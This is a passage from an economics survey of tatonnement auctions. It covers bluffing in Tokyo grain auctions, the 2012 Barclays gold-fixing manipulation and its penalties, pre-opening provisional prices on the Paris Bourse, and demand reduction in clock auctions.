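One of the two reasons Eaves and Williams give for the difference from the experiments is that the same traders met repeatedly, so a trader who bluffed could expect others to respond in later auctions. But participants in the experiments also took part in many auctions, and Goldberg and Tenorio note that the buyers' advantage in Joyce's earlier experiments grew with repetition, so practice can also teach people to manipulate. Tokyo's traders had a much longer future together, which makes reputation matter more, but their profits provide little support for this explanation. If bluffing had damaged a trader's reputation, those who pledged less honestly should have earned less, unless there were too few of them to tell.

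The second reason is that the auctioneer was free to end the auction, which could turn a false pledge into a real trade. Suppose the lone buyer in the first example faces a price of 6 and pledges 2 units instead of 6. With a step size of 0.5, the price falls to 4, where the buyer can pledge 4 units and gain 24. But if the auctioneer ends the auction at 6 and fills the pledge, the buyer gets only 2 units and gains 10, compared with 18 for an honest pledge. Bluffing gives the buyer a higher average gain unless the auctioneer would end the auction at 6 at least 43% of the time.

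Such a high risk seems unlikely in practice, so the auctioneer's discretion alone would hardly stop a buyer with that much power. In the market with ten buyers, a dishonest buyer can gain at most 0.045 but still loses 8 if the auction ends at the wrong moment, so a risk of about 1 in 180 is enough to make the bluff a mistake. The auctioneer's discretion therefore deters bluffing more effectively when there are more traders. Eaves and Williams found that the risk of the auction ending led traders to pledge larger amounts, which supports this part of their explanation.

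Traders who know exactly when an auction will take place can exploit that timing. JPX's *Examination of Trades (Market Surveillance) at TOCOM* describes a dealer on the Tokyo Commodity Exchange who placed sell orders at several prices before the opening auction and cancelled the lowest-priced ones one second before it began, too late for anyone else to respond. The opening price rose, the dealer's remaining orders sold at that higher price, and the dealer later bought the contracts back for less. The exchange fined the dealer's firm. The dealer took almost no risk in overstating supply because the auction would not begin early, whereas a Tokyo Grain Exchange trader could not be sure that a false pledge would have time to lapse.

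This comparison is informal, since the two exchanges differed in other ways, and nobody seems to have tested the Tokyo explanations by changing one rule at a time. A good test would use the same traders and values to compare auctions that have a fixed ending rule with auctions that the auctioneer can stop at any price. It should also vary how much of the market each trader controls. Traders with a stake outside the auction would need separate treatment, because even a small change in price could earn them money on a large position elsewhere. Some auctions try to remove the temptation to move the price by changing what winners pay.

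### Honest without thinking, or honest after thinking

Honest pledges could come from price takers who never think about rivals, or from traders who considered bluffing and decided it was not worth the risk. In a large market, both kinds of trader would pledge nearly the same amounts.

The laboratory evidence makes the first account hard to accept as a general rule. Ordinary participants who faced an honest computer soon tried to move the price, so it would be strange if professional traders had never thought of doing so. Professional dealers on the Tokyo Commodity Exchange had clearly thought of it. But an experienced trader who once learned that small bluffs earn nothing could keep pledging honestly out of habit, without repeating the calculation at every auction. The redbean traders' styles varied with no effect on their profits, which suggests that careful strategy earned them little.

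The equilibrium in which everyone holds out for a price of 5 is another reason for caution. A trader who concludes that honest pledging is best has assumed that the others are honest too. Reasoning alone does not justify that assumption, because the dishonest pledges are also best replies to one another. Years of seeing informative provisional prices could justify it. The most plausible account of the Tokyo auctions is therefore that traders learned from experience what to expect from their rivals, and then needed little or no reasoning to keep their pledges close to what they wanted.

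## The London gold fixing and the trade of 28 June 2012

The Tokyo records show what traders pledged but not what they stood to gain, whereas a regulator established both for one gold auction in London. The London gold fixing was a tatonnement that a few banks held by telephone, and contracts around the world used its result as the price of gold. On 28 June 2012, a trader at Barclays placed orders in the fixing to keep the price below a level at which his bank would owe a customer $3.9 million. The large buyer in the previous section understated demand to buy more cheaply, but this trader cared only about the price, because it determined what his bank owed on a contract outside the auction.

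The fixing began in September 1919, according to ICE Benchmark Administration's *Precious Metals Benchmark Statement* (2018). Despite the fixing's name, the price fluctuated from day to day even under the gold standard, as O'Connor and Lucey show in *The Efficiency of the London Gold Fixing* (2023).

### A tatonnement by telephone

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, describes the procedure in its *Final Notice* (2014) to the trader, Daniel Plunkett. At 10:30 a.m. and 3 p.m. each business day, Barclays, Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Scotiabank and Société Générale joined a private call. One of them, the chairman for that year, opened with the current London price. Each bank combined its customers' orders with its own and declared whether, on balance, it was buying, selling or neither.

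If there were both buyers and sellers, the chairman asked for quantities, which the banks gave in multiples of five bars of about 400 ounces each. The chairman raised the price if buyers wanted more than sellers offered, lowered it if they wanted less, and asked again. Once the difference was 50 bars or less, the chairman could declare the price fixed, and the banks shared the difference among themselves.

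Customers could change or withdraw their orders at any time until then. A bank that needed a moment to recalculate its total called "flag", and the chairman had to wait. Gold kept trading elsewhere during the call, notably as futures on the New York exchange COMEX, whereas Walras's traders had no other market. Customers could watch those prices and adjust their orders.

### Ten minutes on 28 June

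In June 2011 Barclays had sold a customer a digital option, a contract that pays either a fixed sum or nothing. Barclays would owe about $3.9 million if the 3 p.m. fixing a year later was above a barrier of $1,558.96 an ounce, and nothing for that date if it was below. Plunkett managed the bank's risk on the option, and his trading book would bear part of any payment.

The fixing on the afternoon of 27 June ended at $1,573.50, so the barrier still looked far away that evening. Plunkett emailed colleagues that he was hoping for "a mini puke to 1558", which the FCA took to mean a drop in the price.

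The chairman opened the next day's fixing at $1,562. Heavy selling of futures, in which neither Plunkett nor Barclays took part, lowered the trial price to $1,556. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) to Barclays, the price then fell to $1,555 before recovering to $1,558.50, 46 cents below the barrier, where it stayed while the orders changed.

| Time | What changed | Bars wanted | Bars offered | Excess demand |
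|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:06 | Plunkett orders a sale of 100 to 150 bars, and Barclays declares 130 | 155 | 345 | −190 |
| 3:07 | Plunkett withdraws his order, and Barclays withdraws its 130 | 155 | 215 | −60 |
| Soon after | Another bank offers 10 bars fewer | 155 | 205 | −50 |
| By 3:09 | Other orders change as futures rise | 155 | 45 | 110 |
| 3:09 | Plunkett orders a sale of 150 bars, and Barclays declares 100 | 155 | 145 | 10 |

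Two banks then adjusted their orders, and at 3:10 the chairman declared the price fixed at $1,558.50. Barclays did not have to pay, and Plunkett's book gained $1.75 million, not counting hedges. He immediately bought back the 150 bars at a higher price, losing about $114,000, or $1.90 an ounce.

The customer soon asked why the price had ended just below the barrier. Plunkett pointed to futures selling and did not mention his own orders until 2 July, and he later gave untruthful accounts to Barclays and the FCA. Barclays repaid the customer in full. The FCA fined Plunkett £95,600 and banned him from regulated financial work. It fined Barclays £26,033,500 for poor controls and badly managed conflicts of interest between 2004 and 2013, but did not find that the bank itself had acted deliberately. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling early.

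### Selling in order to stop the auction

A price taker makes the same choice whenever the price is the same, unless something else changes. At $1,558.50 Plunkett chose to sell, then not to sell, then to sell again, within about three minutes. Events outside the auction do not explain this, because futures were rising before his last order, which should have made him less willing to sell.

His plan explains the withdrawal. The FCA found that he meant the first sell order to keep the price from rising past the barrier. When the banks declared their figures, sellers were 190 bars ahead, so the chairman would probably have lowered the price and held another round. The lower price would also have been below the barrier, but another round could have brought in new buyers. Withdrawing the order moved the gap toward the 50 bars at which the chairman could stop. The order and its withdrawal were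 therefore both meant to end the auction at $1,558.50.

The other banks heard only Barclays' total and could not tell Plunkett's order from a customer's. In Pouget's tatonnement, price movements were informative because the insiders traded on what they knew about the asset. In London, anyone who took the 130 bars as a sign that a well-informed seller expected gold to fall would have been wrong. From 3:06, the figures and the price the chairman chose in response to them reflected one trader's plan as well as supply and demand.

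Leaving aside hedges and the risk of punishment, a loss of $114,000 was worth accepting if it raised the chance of the price ending below the barrier by only about 7 percentage points.

A stake outside the auction is harder to deal with than under-revelation, as an invented example shows. Suppose excess demand at price p is 10 × (10 − p), so the auction clears at 10, and the good also trades outside at 10. A dealer will save 50 if the auction ends at or below a barrier that lies d below 10. To bring the price down to the barrier, the dealer has to sell 10d units there and buy them back outside at 10, which loses 10d². With the barrier at 9, the dealer sells 10 units and loses 10. The plan is profitable as long as d is less than about 2.2.

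If the market is ten times as deep, the loss is 100d² and the plan pays only if d is less than about 0.7. But if the barrier is 0.1 away, the dealer loses only 1. In the previous section, adding traders nearly eliminated the gain from holding back because that gain came from the trade itself, but the saving on an option doesn't shrink as the auction grows. A deeper market only reduces the distance over which the dealer can profitably push the price. The FCA likewise said that Plunkett's orders would have been less likely to affect the customer if the barrier had been further away.

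The customer has the opposite incentive. The FICC Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes rules of conduct for banks, notes in its *Binary Options standard for the Commodities markets* (2016) that both sides may want to place large orders near the barrier. In the invented market, a customer who stands to lose 50 can cancel the dealer's sale by buying nearly as much. A purchase large enough to deter the dealer would push the price above 10, so the customer would lose money on it and would rather buy less. The dealer could then profitably sell again. No two definite orders are best replies to each other, so iterated elimination cannot lead to such a pair. *No-Arbitrage Commodity Option Pricing with Market Manipulation* (2019) studies a more elaborate version, in which a producer and a trader who have exchanged a derivative can each move the commodity's price at a cost.

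### Price, convergence and reasoning

On the price test, the fixing probably differed from the result of an honest tatonnement by about a tenth of one percent. When Plunkett placed his last order, futures stood around $1,560, and the FCA thought that a higher trial price would probably have been near that level. Most users of the benchmark would hardly notice this difference, but $3.9 million depended on it. The price that honest orders would have produced can only be estimated, because customers were still revising their orders.

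The auction converged, but partly because of the manipulation. Without Barclays' sale the banks wanted 110 more bars than they offered, so the chairman could not have ended the auction at that price. The other banks could not have begun to deduce how their rivals would act, since they had no reason to know that the option depended on this fixing, let alone that everyone knew it.

The emails and orders, timed to the minute, are unusually good evidence of the trader's reasoning. They show that he understood the chairman's rule and responded to the declared totals. They don't show him thinking about what the other banks believed, and he didn't need to. The notices do not give those banks' reasons for changing their figures, although the large changes before 3:09 coincided with the rise in futures, as would be expected of price takers.

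The FCA identified one such trade, but Barclays did not formally record its traders' orders in the fixing until February 2013, so the lack of other known cases is weak evidence that such trades were rare.

### What price data can and cannot show

Researchers outside the banks had only prices and trading volumes. Caminschi and Heaney (2014), in *Fixing a Leaky Fixing*, studied gold futures and an exchange-traded fund around the afternoon fixing. Trading volume and price swings jumped as soon as the call began, well before the result was published. The direction of trades in the opening minutes predicted whether the fixing would end higher or lower, in some cases more than 90% of the time. Informed traders could profit for about four minutes, and nothing significant happened after publication.

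This is strong evidence that information leaked from the call. It does not show that anyone distorted the price, because people who knew the true state of supply and demand could have traded profitably on that knowledge alone.

Other work looked for a bias. *Any Silver Linings* (2014) examined the similar silver fixing from 2000 to 2013 and found that the price dipped by 0.10% to 0.12% around it. For gold, a draft paper by Rosa Abrantes-Metz and Albert Metz reported that most large moves during the afternoon fixing were downward, including 92% of those in 2010. The researchers thought the banks might be cooperating.

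The analyst Peter Fertig replied in *Has There Been a Decade of London PM Gold Fixing Manipulation?*, an article in the magazine of the London Bullion Market Association, a trade body whose members included the fixing banks. He argued that central banks and mining companies used the fixing to sell large amounts at an official price, while typical buyers such as jewellers had less need of it. The afternoon call also began at 10 a.m. in New York, when the US publishes some economic statistics. He added that banks wanting to push the price down would have to sell an unknown quantity and take a large risk.

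The first two points could reasonably explain a downward drift. The events of 28 June weaken the third, at least for a single trader near a barrier. Plunkett did not know the quantity beforehand either, but he learned it from the declared figures and changed his order.

Investors who had sold gold and related products sued the banks in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. In *In re Commodity Exchange, Inc., Gold Futures and Options Trading Litigation* (2016), the judge let part of the case against the five banks proceed. The investors alleged that the price had fallen during the afternoon fixing on at least 60% of trading days in every year from 2001 to 2012. The pattern stopped in 2013, when regulators were examining benchmarks, but it returned in 2014, and the investors did not explain why. They also had no direct evidence of messages between the banks. Deutsche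 Bank agreed to settle in 2016, and in a 2022 decision in the same case the judge certified a class for a settlement with HSBC, but neither settlement decides whether the statistics were right.

The one proven case shows how little can be inferred about intent from such statistics. The fixing of 28 June opened at $1,562 and ended at $1,558.50, so a search for suspicious days would count it as a fall of $3.50. But independent futures selling caused the fall, and the manipulation prevented a partial recovery.

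### The electronic auction

The last telephone fixing took place on 19 March 2015. The next day ICE Benchmark Administration, a company regulated by the FCA, began running an electronic auction whose result is called the LBMA Gold Price. The auction is still a tatonnement, as the bullion dealer BullionVault (2015) noted at the time.

The January 2026 version of ICE Benchmark Administration's *LBMA Gold Price and LBMA Silver Price Methodology* describes an auction with 30-second rounds. An algorithm sets the price for each round, using the state of the market and the activity in the auction. Participants can enter, change or cancel orders until the round ends, when the system freezes them. If the gap between buying and selling is within the threshold, normally 10,000 ounces, the auction ends and the direct participants share the gap equally.

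Because an algorithm has replaced the chairman, no participating bank chooses the next price. The threshold is now 25 bars, half the old one. That change alone would not have stopped Plunkett, whose last order left a gap of only 10 bars. The limit of 100,000 ounces on a single order would not have stopped him either, and Intercontinental Exchange's *IBA Gold Auction Specification* (2025) explains it as a guard against typing errors. The administrator can raise the threshold, up to 4,000 ounces per direct participant, if an auction seems unable to finish.

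More participants probably make a bigger difference. ICE Benchmark Administration's 2017 factsheet, *The LBMA Gold & LBMA Silver Prices*, reports that direct participants had tripled from four to 12 and average volume had doubled to about 80,000 ounces. Plunkett's last order was for 60,000 ounces, more than the average auction had traded before the change.

All participants now see the same public information at the same time, which removes much of the advantage that Caminschi and Heaney found. Markets seem to have benefited. Aspris, Foley and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a New Fix*, found that silver's electronic auction, which let participants watch orders arrive, needed less time to find a price. Aspris, Foley and O'Neill (2020), in *Benchmarks in the spotlight*, found smaller gaps between buying and selling prices on the exchanges after the reforms, and more orders available to trade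 against. These studies measure how well the markets work but don't test for manipulation, and visible orders could also help a manipulator calculate how much to sell.

The main deterrent is that manipulators are now easier to catch. The system logs every change to an order, separates banks' own orders from their customers', and alerts analysts to suspicious activity. The administrator can pause an auction, or cancel an order that threatens the process if it cannot reach the participant who placed it. Britain also moved in 2015 to make misconduct in the fixings a crime.

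Other rules deal with the outside stake itself. In February 2013 Barclays barred traders from taking part in the fixing if they were party to an option like Plunkett's that depended on it. ICE Benchmark Administration's *Code of Conduct for the IBA Precious Metals Auctions* (2019) requires participants to manage conflicts between their auction orders and products tied to the price. FMSB's 2016 standard forbids trading to trigger an option or to stop it from being triggered, but allows traders to hedge genuine risks. Hedging near a barrier can require large orders, so the same sale might be permitted or forbidden depending on its purpose.

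Because of this uncertainty, some firms may keep their own orders out of the auctions for fear of breaking conduct rules, according to FMSB's *Standard for the Conduct of Participants in LBMA Precious Metal Auctions* (2022). Those orders help when the auction price is too low, because a bank can buy in the auction and sell at the higher price outside, which pushes the auction price back up. FMSB therefore encourages them, but not when a bank uses knowledge of a customer's large order to move the price early and then trades the other way. In the invented market, the dealer's loss grew in proportion to the market's depth, so rules that reduce depth by deterring honest traders make it cheaper to push the price past a barrier.

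## Provisional prices before the opening of the Paris Bourse

In the London gold fixing, only five banks heard the figures behind each trial price. The Paris Bourse, the nearest counterpart to Walras's theory in his own day, shows such figures to everyone. Since 1986 it has opened its continuous market with a call auction. For more than an hour beforehand, traders can place, change and withdraw orders while the exchange publishes the price at which the auction would clear at that moment. Because traders can withdraw orders without penalty, a provisional price might reflect what they want to trade or might be meaningless.

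### Moving orders instead of a moving price

Boussetta, Lescourret and Moinas describe the rules in *The Role of Pre-Opening Mechanisms in Fragmented Markets* (2018). The exchange, now part of Euronext, accepts orders from 7:15 a.m. and opens at 9:00. After each new order, it recalculates the price at which the most shares would trade. At the opening, the same calculation sets one price for everyone, and unfilled orders pass into continuous trading.

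In an invented example, buyers have ordered 300 shares at up to 52 euros, 200 at up to 51 and 100 at up to 50. Sellers have offered 200 shares at 49 or more, 200 at 50 or more and 200 at 51 or more.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| 50 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| 51 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| 52 | 300 | 600 | 300 |

The provisional price is 51. If the buyer of 300 shares withdraws, the most that can trade is 300 shares at 50, so the provisional price drops to 50.

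As in a tatonnement, nobody trades until the end, and traders can respond to a public price by revising what they offer to trade. But the auctioneer in a tatonnement searches for the price that balances fixed supply and demand by asking traders about one price at a time. At the Bourse, each limit order already covers every price, so the computer finds the clearing price at once, as Goeree and Lindsay's computer did. The price moves only when the orders change, and the process ends at a set time whether or not the price has settled.

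A price taker who knew exactly what a share was worth could place one order at any time and leave it unchanged. Traders who keep revising their orders are either learning something from the provisional price or trying to influence it.

### Testing for noise

Biais, Hillion and Spatt (1999), in *Price discovery and learning during the preopening period in the Paris bourse*, compare two hypotheses about provisional prices. The first is that they are noise, because traders can cancel the orders behind them. The second is that they reflect learning, so each price is the best estimate of the share's value given what the market knows so far.

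The test is a regression, a method of fitting a straight line through many observations. For a given time before the opening, it compares two numbers for each share and each morning:

change in price by the end of the day = a + b × (provisional price − yesterday's closing price) + error

Suppose a share closed yesterday at 100 and the provisional price is 102. If b is 1, the share will close today at 102 on average, apart from any constant drift a. If b is 0, the provisional price does not help predict the day's change. When provisional prices mix information and noise, b falls between 0 and 1. If half their variation comes from real news and half from unrelated noise, b is 0.5, and a provisional rise of 2 predicts an average rise of only 1 by the close.

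Biais, Hillion and Spatt could not reject the noise hypothesis early in the pre-opening period. Provisional prices became more informative and more accurate as the opening approached, while traders could still cancel their orders for free. Near the opening, the researchers could no longer reject the learning hypothesis.

The regression measures whether provisional prices contain information, whatever the traders were thinking. The slope would also rise if everyone placed honest orders without considering other traders, but most did so late. The pattern of orders gives a further clue to what traders were thinking. An INSEAD abstract, listed under *An Empirical Analysis of the Limit Order Book*, reports that orders came faster toward the end of the period, that large orders tended to come later than small ones, and that traders were more likely to hide or modify large orders. Large orders are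 the most likely to move the price, so the traders who place them have the most reason to think about how others will react.

### How fast honest traders would learn

Xavier Vives modelled the pre-opening as an "information tatonnement", which he explains in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009). In his model, many small traders each have an imprecise private signal of a share's value. They place orders in every round, while others trade at random, regardless of its value. The exchange then announces a provisional price. The market may open in any round. If it does not, the orders lapse and the traders place new ones, having seen the provisional price.

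When no trader is large enough to affect the price, each submits orders as if the market were about to open, and nobody bluffs. The price then converges to the true value, but slowly if there are no market makers, who stand ready to trade at a price equal to the expected value. Without them, the typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. As the public price becomes more accurate, traders give less weight to their own signals, so each round adds less new information.

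With competitive market makers, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes only four times as many rounds. The market makers absorb orders with smaller and smaller price changes, so traders face less risk that the final price will differ from the last one they saw, and they act more strongly on their signals.

In this version, the informed traders' orders get smaller over time because the price leaves them less and less of an advantage, whereas in Paris orders accelerated.

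### An informed trader who expects others to learn

Medrano and Vives (2001), in *Strategic Behavior and Price Discovery*, added one large trader who knows the share's value exactly. This insider's order is profitable only if the market opens in that round. If it does not open, the order has given away information, and the price in later rounds will be closer to the true value. The insider therefore weighs two amounts:

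expected profit = chance of opening now × profit now + chance of not opening × expected profit later

Early on, the market is unlikely to open, so the insider cares more about protecting later profit. Placing no orders would not be enough, because the small informed traders' orders would still reveal the share's value. Medrano and Vives find that the insider orders in the wrong direction, selling when the share is too cheap, to cancel out their effect.

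In an example with invented numbers, the small informed traders together order 0.2 units for every euro by which the share is too cheap. If the insider orders another 0.3, total orders are 0.5 units per euro. If the insider instead sells 0.15, the total is only 0.05. The information that one round adds to the price is proportional to the square of this total, so the false order cuts it to a hundredth of what an honest order would add. The insider never cancels the others' orders completely, so the price continues to improve slightly.

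As the opening becomes likely, a false order might well result in an actual, losing trade, so the insider switches to honest orders and information enters the price much faster. The price moves toward the true value but does not reach it, even at the end. An insider with no informed competitors would have no rival orders to cancel out and would trade less than in a single auction.

The late burst of information agrees with what Biais, Hillion and Spatt found in Paris, but it is weak evidence of false orders. Informed traders who waited until the last minutes to place orders would produce much the same burst, and so would traders who received their information late.

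### A buyer and a seller who can both gain

In Medrano and Vives's model, the insider gains from confusing the other traders. In many markets traders also have a common interest in trading more, and provisional orders might help them agree. Biais, Bisière and Pouget designed their experiment around this possibility (the section on Pouget's call auction covers their finding about manipulative orders). Each unit of an asset is worth 4 to a buyer and nothing to a seller, and both know these values. They can trade up to 9 units in some rounds and up to 11 in others.

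The seller and the buyer each choose between two schedules. A generous seller offers 8 units at a price of 1 or more and the rest at 2 or more. A cautious seller asks at least 2 for the first 8 units and at least 3 for the rest. A generous buyer bids up to 3 for the first 8 units and up to 2 for the rest, while a cautious buyer bids up to 2 and then up to 1. They trade all the units if both are generous and only 8 otherwise. If only one is generous, that trader gets a worse price. The table gives the seller's gain first.

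| | Cautious buyer | Generous buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious seller | 16, 16 | 20, 12 |
| Generous seller | 12, 20 | 18, 18 with 9 units; 22, 22 with 11 units |

With 9 units, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Caution earns each player more whatever the other does, so one round of eliminating dominated strategies leaves both cautious. Each then earns 16, although both would earn 18 if neither were cautious.

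With 11 units, each trader's best reply is to match the other's order, whether generous or cautious. Both pairs are equilibria, so iterated elimination can't remove either schedule. Both traders earn more if both are generous, but caution is safer. A trader who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either schedule expects 18 from caution and 17 from generosity. Generosity becomes the better choice only when the other is more than two-thirds likely to be generous, and a trader can't infer that probability even from full knowledge of the other's payoffs and rationality. The difficulty here is agreeing on which of two equilibria to play, whereas in Pouget's call auction it was finding the only one.

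Provisional orders that traders can cancel freely are an example of what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and do not themselves affect payoffs. Economists disagree about whether cheap talk should help in the 11-unit game. Joseph Farrell argued in 1987 that a promise is credible if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. A seller's promise to be generous meets this condition, since a seller who expects a generous buyer earns 22 by being generous and 20 by being cautious. Robert Aumann replied in 1990 that a cautious seller would make the same promise. Either kind of seller earns more if the buyer is generous, so the buyer cannot infer the seller's plan from the promise.

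### Broken promises in Toulouse

Biais, Bisière and Pouget put the question to 156 master's students in Toulouse. The computer paired them anonymously, with a new random partner in each of 15 rounds, and paid them according to their gains. They traded under one of three procedures:

- a call auction on its own
- a call auction after a non-binding stage, in which both placed orders and saw the result before the computer cancelled the orders and asked for new ones
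- a call auction after a binding stage, in which each could place a firm order or wait and see what the other did

For most participants the number of units alternated between 9 and 11 every five rounds, so that some met the prisoner's dilemma first.

With 9 units, 64% of the provisional orders in the non-binding stage were generous. Participants who placed one then ordered cautiously in the real auction 93% of the time. These bluffs rarely worked, since only 9% of participants who saw a generous order from their partner responded with one. But they did harm later, when the number of units rose to 11 and keeping a promise could have been worthwhile. The table shows the results of rounds with 11 units for participants whose number of units alternated.

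| With 11 units | Call auction alone | Non-binding stage first | Binding stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous orders in rounds 1–5 | 76% | 61% | 73% |
| Generous orders in rounds 6–10, after playing with 9 units | 58% | 51% | 88% |
| Generous orders in rounds 11–15, after playing with 9 units | 54% | 57% | 91% |
| Pairs in which both were generous | 40% | 39% | 75% |
| Pairs in which only one was generous | 45% | 33% | 17% |
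| Average total gain of a pair, out of 44 | 36.8 | 36.7 | 40.6 |

The non-binding stage made mismatches less common, but both orders in a pair were cautious more often, so the gains were no higher than without provisional orders. In the first five rounds, participants with 11 units answered a generous provisional order with a generous real one 70% of the time. Those who had already spent five rounds with 9 units did so 58% of the time.

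Biais, Bisière and Pouget attribute the decline to bitter experience, but their control sessions support only part of that explanation. One group of 20 people traded 11 units in every round with a non-binding stage. If the explanation is right, their share of generous orders should not have declined between the first five rounds and the next five, and it did not. But the share started at only 43% and fell to 26% in the last five rounds. The prisoner's dilemma therefore can't be the only source of distrust, and Aumann's argument would explain the rest. The samples are also small, with only 20 people in the call auction without a first stage.

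The binding stage worked because it let one trader move first. Once a buyer has placed a firm generous order, the seller no longer has to trust the buyer, and the seller's best reply is to be generous too. Both could still commit to caution in the first stage, but waiting is never worse than that, and it is better if there is any chance that the other will be generous, even by mistake. With 11 units, 53% of participants placed a firm generous order in the first stage and 44% waited. Those who waited and saw a generous order matched it 82% of the time.

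### Opening at an uncertain moment

Exchanges can hardly forbid traders to cancel orders, so several keep the exact time of the opening uncertain instead. Under Deutsche Börse's rules for Xetra, the German electronic exchange, which Biais, Bisière and Pouget quote, the collection of orders ends at a random time to avoid price manipulation. Since August 2015, Euronext's opening and closing auctions have also taken place at a random time within a 30-second window. A dealer who waited until one second before the expected deadline to cancel, as the Tokyo Commodity Exchange dealer did, would risk being too late.

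In the published version of their experiment, Biais and colleagues (2014) added a random opening time. It deterred manipulation but also made communication costly, and binding orders still produced the largest gains. The payoffs in the table suggest why. Suppose the market has a one-in-four chance of opening before anyone can revise a provisional order. A generous order that meets a cautious one then lowers its owner's average payoff by 1, because a quarter of the time the trader earns 12 instead of 16. This loss falls on traders making sincere promises as well as on bluffers. In Medrano and Vives's model, random openings likewise limit false orders without removing the incentive for them.

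In theory, coordination is more likely when orders become binding gradually. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014), in *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, study players who prepare an action before a deadline and get chances to change it at random times. In their model, when two players both prefer the same outcome to all others, as in the 11-unit game, that outcome is the only equilibrium outcome.

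Traders reason backward from the deadline. A trader who gets a chance to revise just before the end expects no further changes, and so matches the other's standing order. If both orders are cautious earlier on, the seller can therefore switch to a generous order and expect the buyer to match it at the next opportunity. With the payoffs above, switching is better for the seller than leaving both orders cautious if the buyer has more than a 40% chance of getting that opportunity. Once both orders are generous, neither trader wants to change.

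The argument depends on the two traders revising at different moments. Calcagno and colleagues mention Nasdaq and Euronext as places where traders prepare orders this way. In the Toulouse experiment, the computer cancelled both provisional orders and asked for new ones simultaneously, so the traders faced the original game again in their last decision. Provisional orders that stay in place unless someone changes them may therefore help more than the experiment suggests, if traders can follow the backward reasoning.

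### Early and late orders on Euronext

Boussetta and colleagues report that the opening auction's share of daily trading fell from about 10% in the 1990s data of Biais, Hillion and Spatt to under 2% in 2012 and 2013. By then, rival platforms such as Chi-X were trading the same French shares without an opening auction. Provisional prices in Paris still predicted the closing price, and did so better as the opening approached. They also overshot, in that a share whose provisional price had risen tended to fall back in the first 15 minutes of trading. This could mean that people in a hurry to buy had pushed the price up, and that other traders charged them for supplying the shares. The same reversal would occur if traders had deliberately inflated the opening price.

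In *Click First or Last?* (2025), the same three researchers grouped the traders in 97 French shares by whether they traded at high speed and whether they acted for themselves or for a client, using data that did not name them. Orders came in two waves, one in the first minutes after 7:15 and a larger one just before 9:00. Slow brokers acting for clients dominated the first wave. Many of their orders were serious, since 45% of all orders from the first half-hour traded at some point that day, compared with 7% of those from the last half-hour. Fast, profitable firms trading for themselves placed their orders late, and placed more late orders when a company had just announced its earnings.

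Even the earliest provisional prices carried information, unlike those of the 1990s, and a change in the rules may be part of the reason. A few years after the earlier study, the exchange stopped sharing out trades proportionally when supply and demand at the opening price did not match, and began to fill the oldest orders first. An early order now earns a place in the queue, which its owner loses by cancelling. That place is worth more when the tick size, the smallest step between two permitted prices, is larger. The slow brokers placed more early orders after the tick size increased, which supports this explanation, although much else in the market changed over those two decades.

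The two waves resemble the U-shaped pattern of trading volume that Medrano and Vives's model predicts. In the model, though, informed traders drive the early volume, with the insider and the small traders on opposite sides, whereas on Euronext the best-informed firms were mostly absent early on. They seem to have waited to protect their information, which also involves reasoning about what others will learn. The researchers found late orders from fast firms that went against the slow brokers' earlier ones, but these looked like ordinary profit-seeking from supplying what the brokers wanted. In an interview for Toulouse School of Economics' *First moves* (2025), Sophie Moinas, one of the three researchers, said they could not rule out fake orders.

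A computer failure on 6 June 2013 provided a test of what the pre-opening contributes. Euronext could not accept orders until 9:21 and opened at 10:00, while Chi-X had been trading since 9:00. Fast firms moved to Chi-X, but prices there were less accurate than usual. On other days, some thinly traded shares opened late because they had attracted too few orders, but the pre-opening took place normally and prices on Chi-X showed no significant loss of accuracy. The comparison suggests that traders on both exchanges relied more on the provisional prices than on the auction itself. However, the failure happened on only one morning and may have unsettled traders in other ways.

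### Waiting for the price to come closer

Other exchanges show provisional prices in different forms. *Why Is the Bid Price Greater than the Ask?* studied 50 active Nasdaq shares when the exchange had no call auction, and found that the non-binding quotes market makers posted in the hour and a half before trading also contained information. Exchanges also differ in how much they reveal. Boussetta and colleagues cite a 2009 comparison by Peter Hoffmann and Jos van Bommel, in which Euronext's open order book led to more accurate prices than Xetra's less transparent opening.

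As an auction in Paris nears its end, changes in the provisional price tend to become smaller but more frequent. Challet (2019), in *Strategic behaviour and indicative price diffusion in Paris Stock Exchange auctions*, shows that these two tendencies alone do not explain why the price's path is close to a random walk. The explanation also depends on traders holding back buy orders until other people's sell orders have lowered the provisional price, and holding back sell orders until it has risen. *Dynamical regularities of US equities opening and closing auctions* reports that provisional prices in American auctions tend to return to their average because imbalances between buying and selling do, and also links this to strategic behaviour.

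In a tatonnement, buyers want more when the price falls. In Paris, a buyer whose demand at each price was fixed could have submitted a limit order at the lower price from the start. Buyers who appear only after the price falls must have learned something from the fall or been hiding their demand. Their orders then correct the provisional price much as Walras described, but they come from traders who have been watching one another.

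## Rising-price auctions that reward honest bids

The large buyer in the section on Tokyo gained by asking for less because the lower price applied to every unit. Auction designers can remove that incentive by changing what winners pay, while still finding the price by tatonnement. Most of their work starts from the clock auction, a tatonnement in which the price only rises. The auctioneer announces a price, bidders reply with the quantities they want, and the price rises until demand no longer exceeds supply.

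### Why bidders for several units hold back

*An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) explains the problem using an example loosely based on the first US auction of radio spectrum. Five identical licences are for sale, and no firm may win more than three. The table shows what each licence is worth to each firm, in millions of dollars.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Firm E |
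|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First licence | 123 | 75 | 125 | 85 | 45 |
| Second licence | 113 | 5 | 125 | 65 | 25 |
| Third licence | 103 | 3 | 49 | 7 | 5 |

An honest firm asks for every licence that is worth more to it than the current price. If all five firms do so, the clock stops at 85, with three licences going to A and two to C. If winners pay the final price for each licence, A pays 255 for licences worth 339 to it and gains 84.

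A can do better by stopping the clock earlier. When B leaves at 75, the remaining firms want six licences. If A then cuts its demand from three to two, the auction ends, and A pays 150 for licences worth 236, a gain of 86. D gets the licence A gave up, although it is worth 103 to A and only 85 to D. Economists call this demand reduction.

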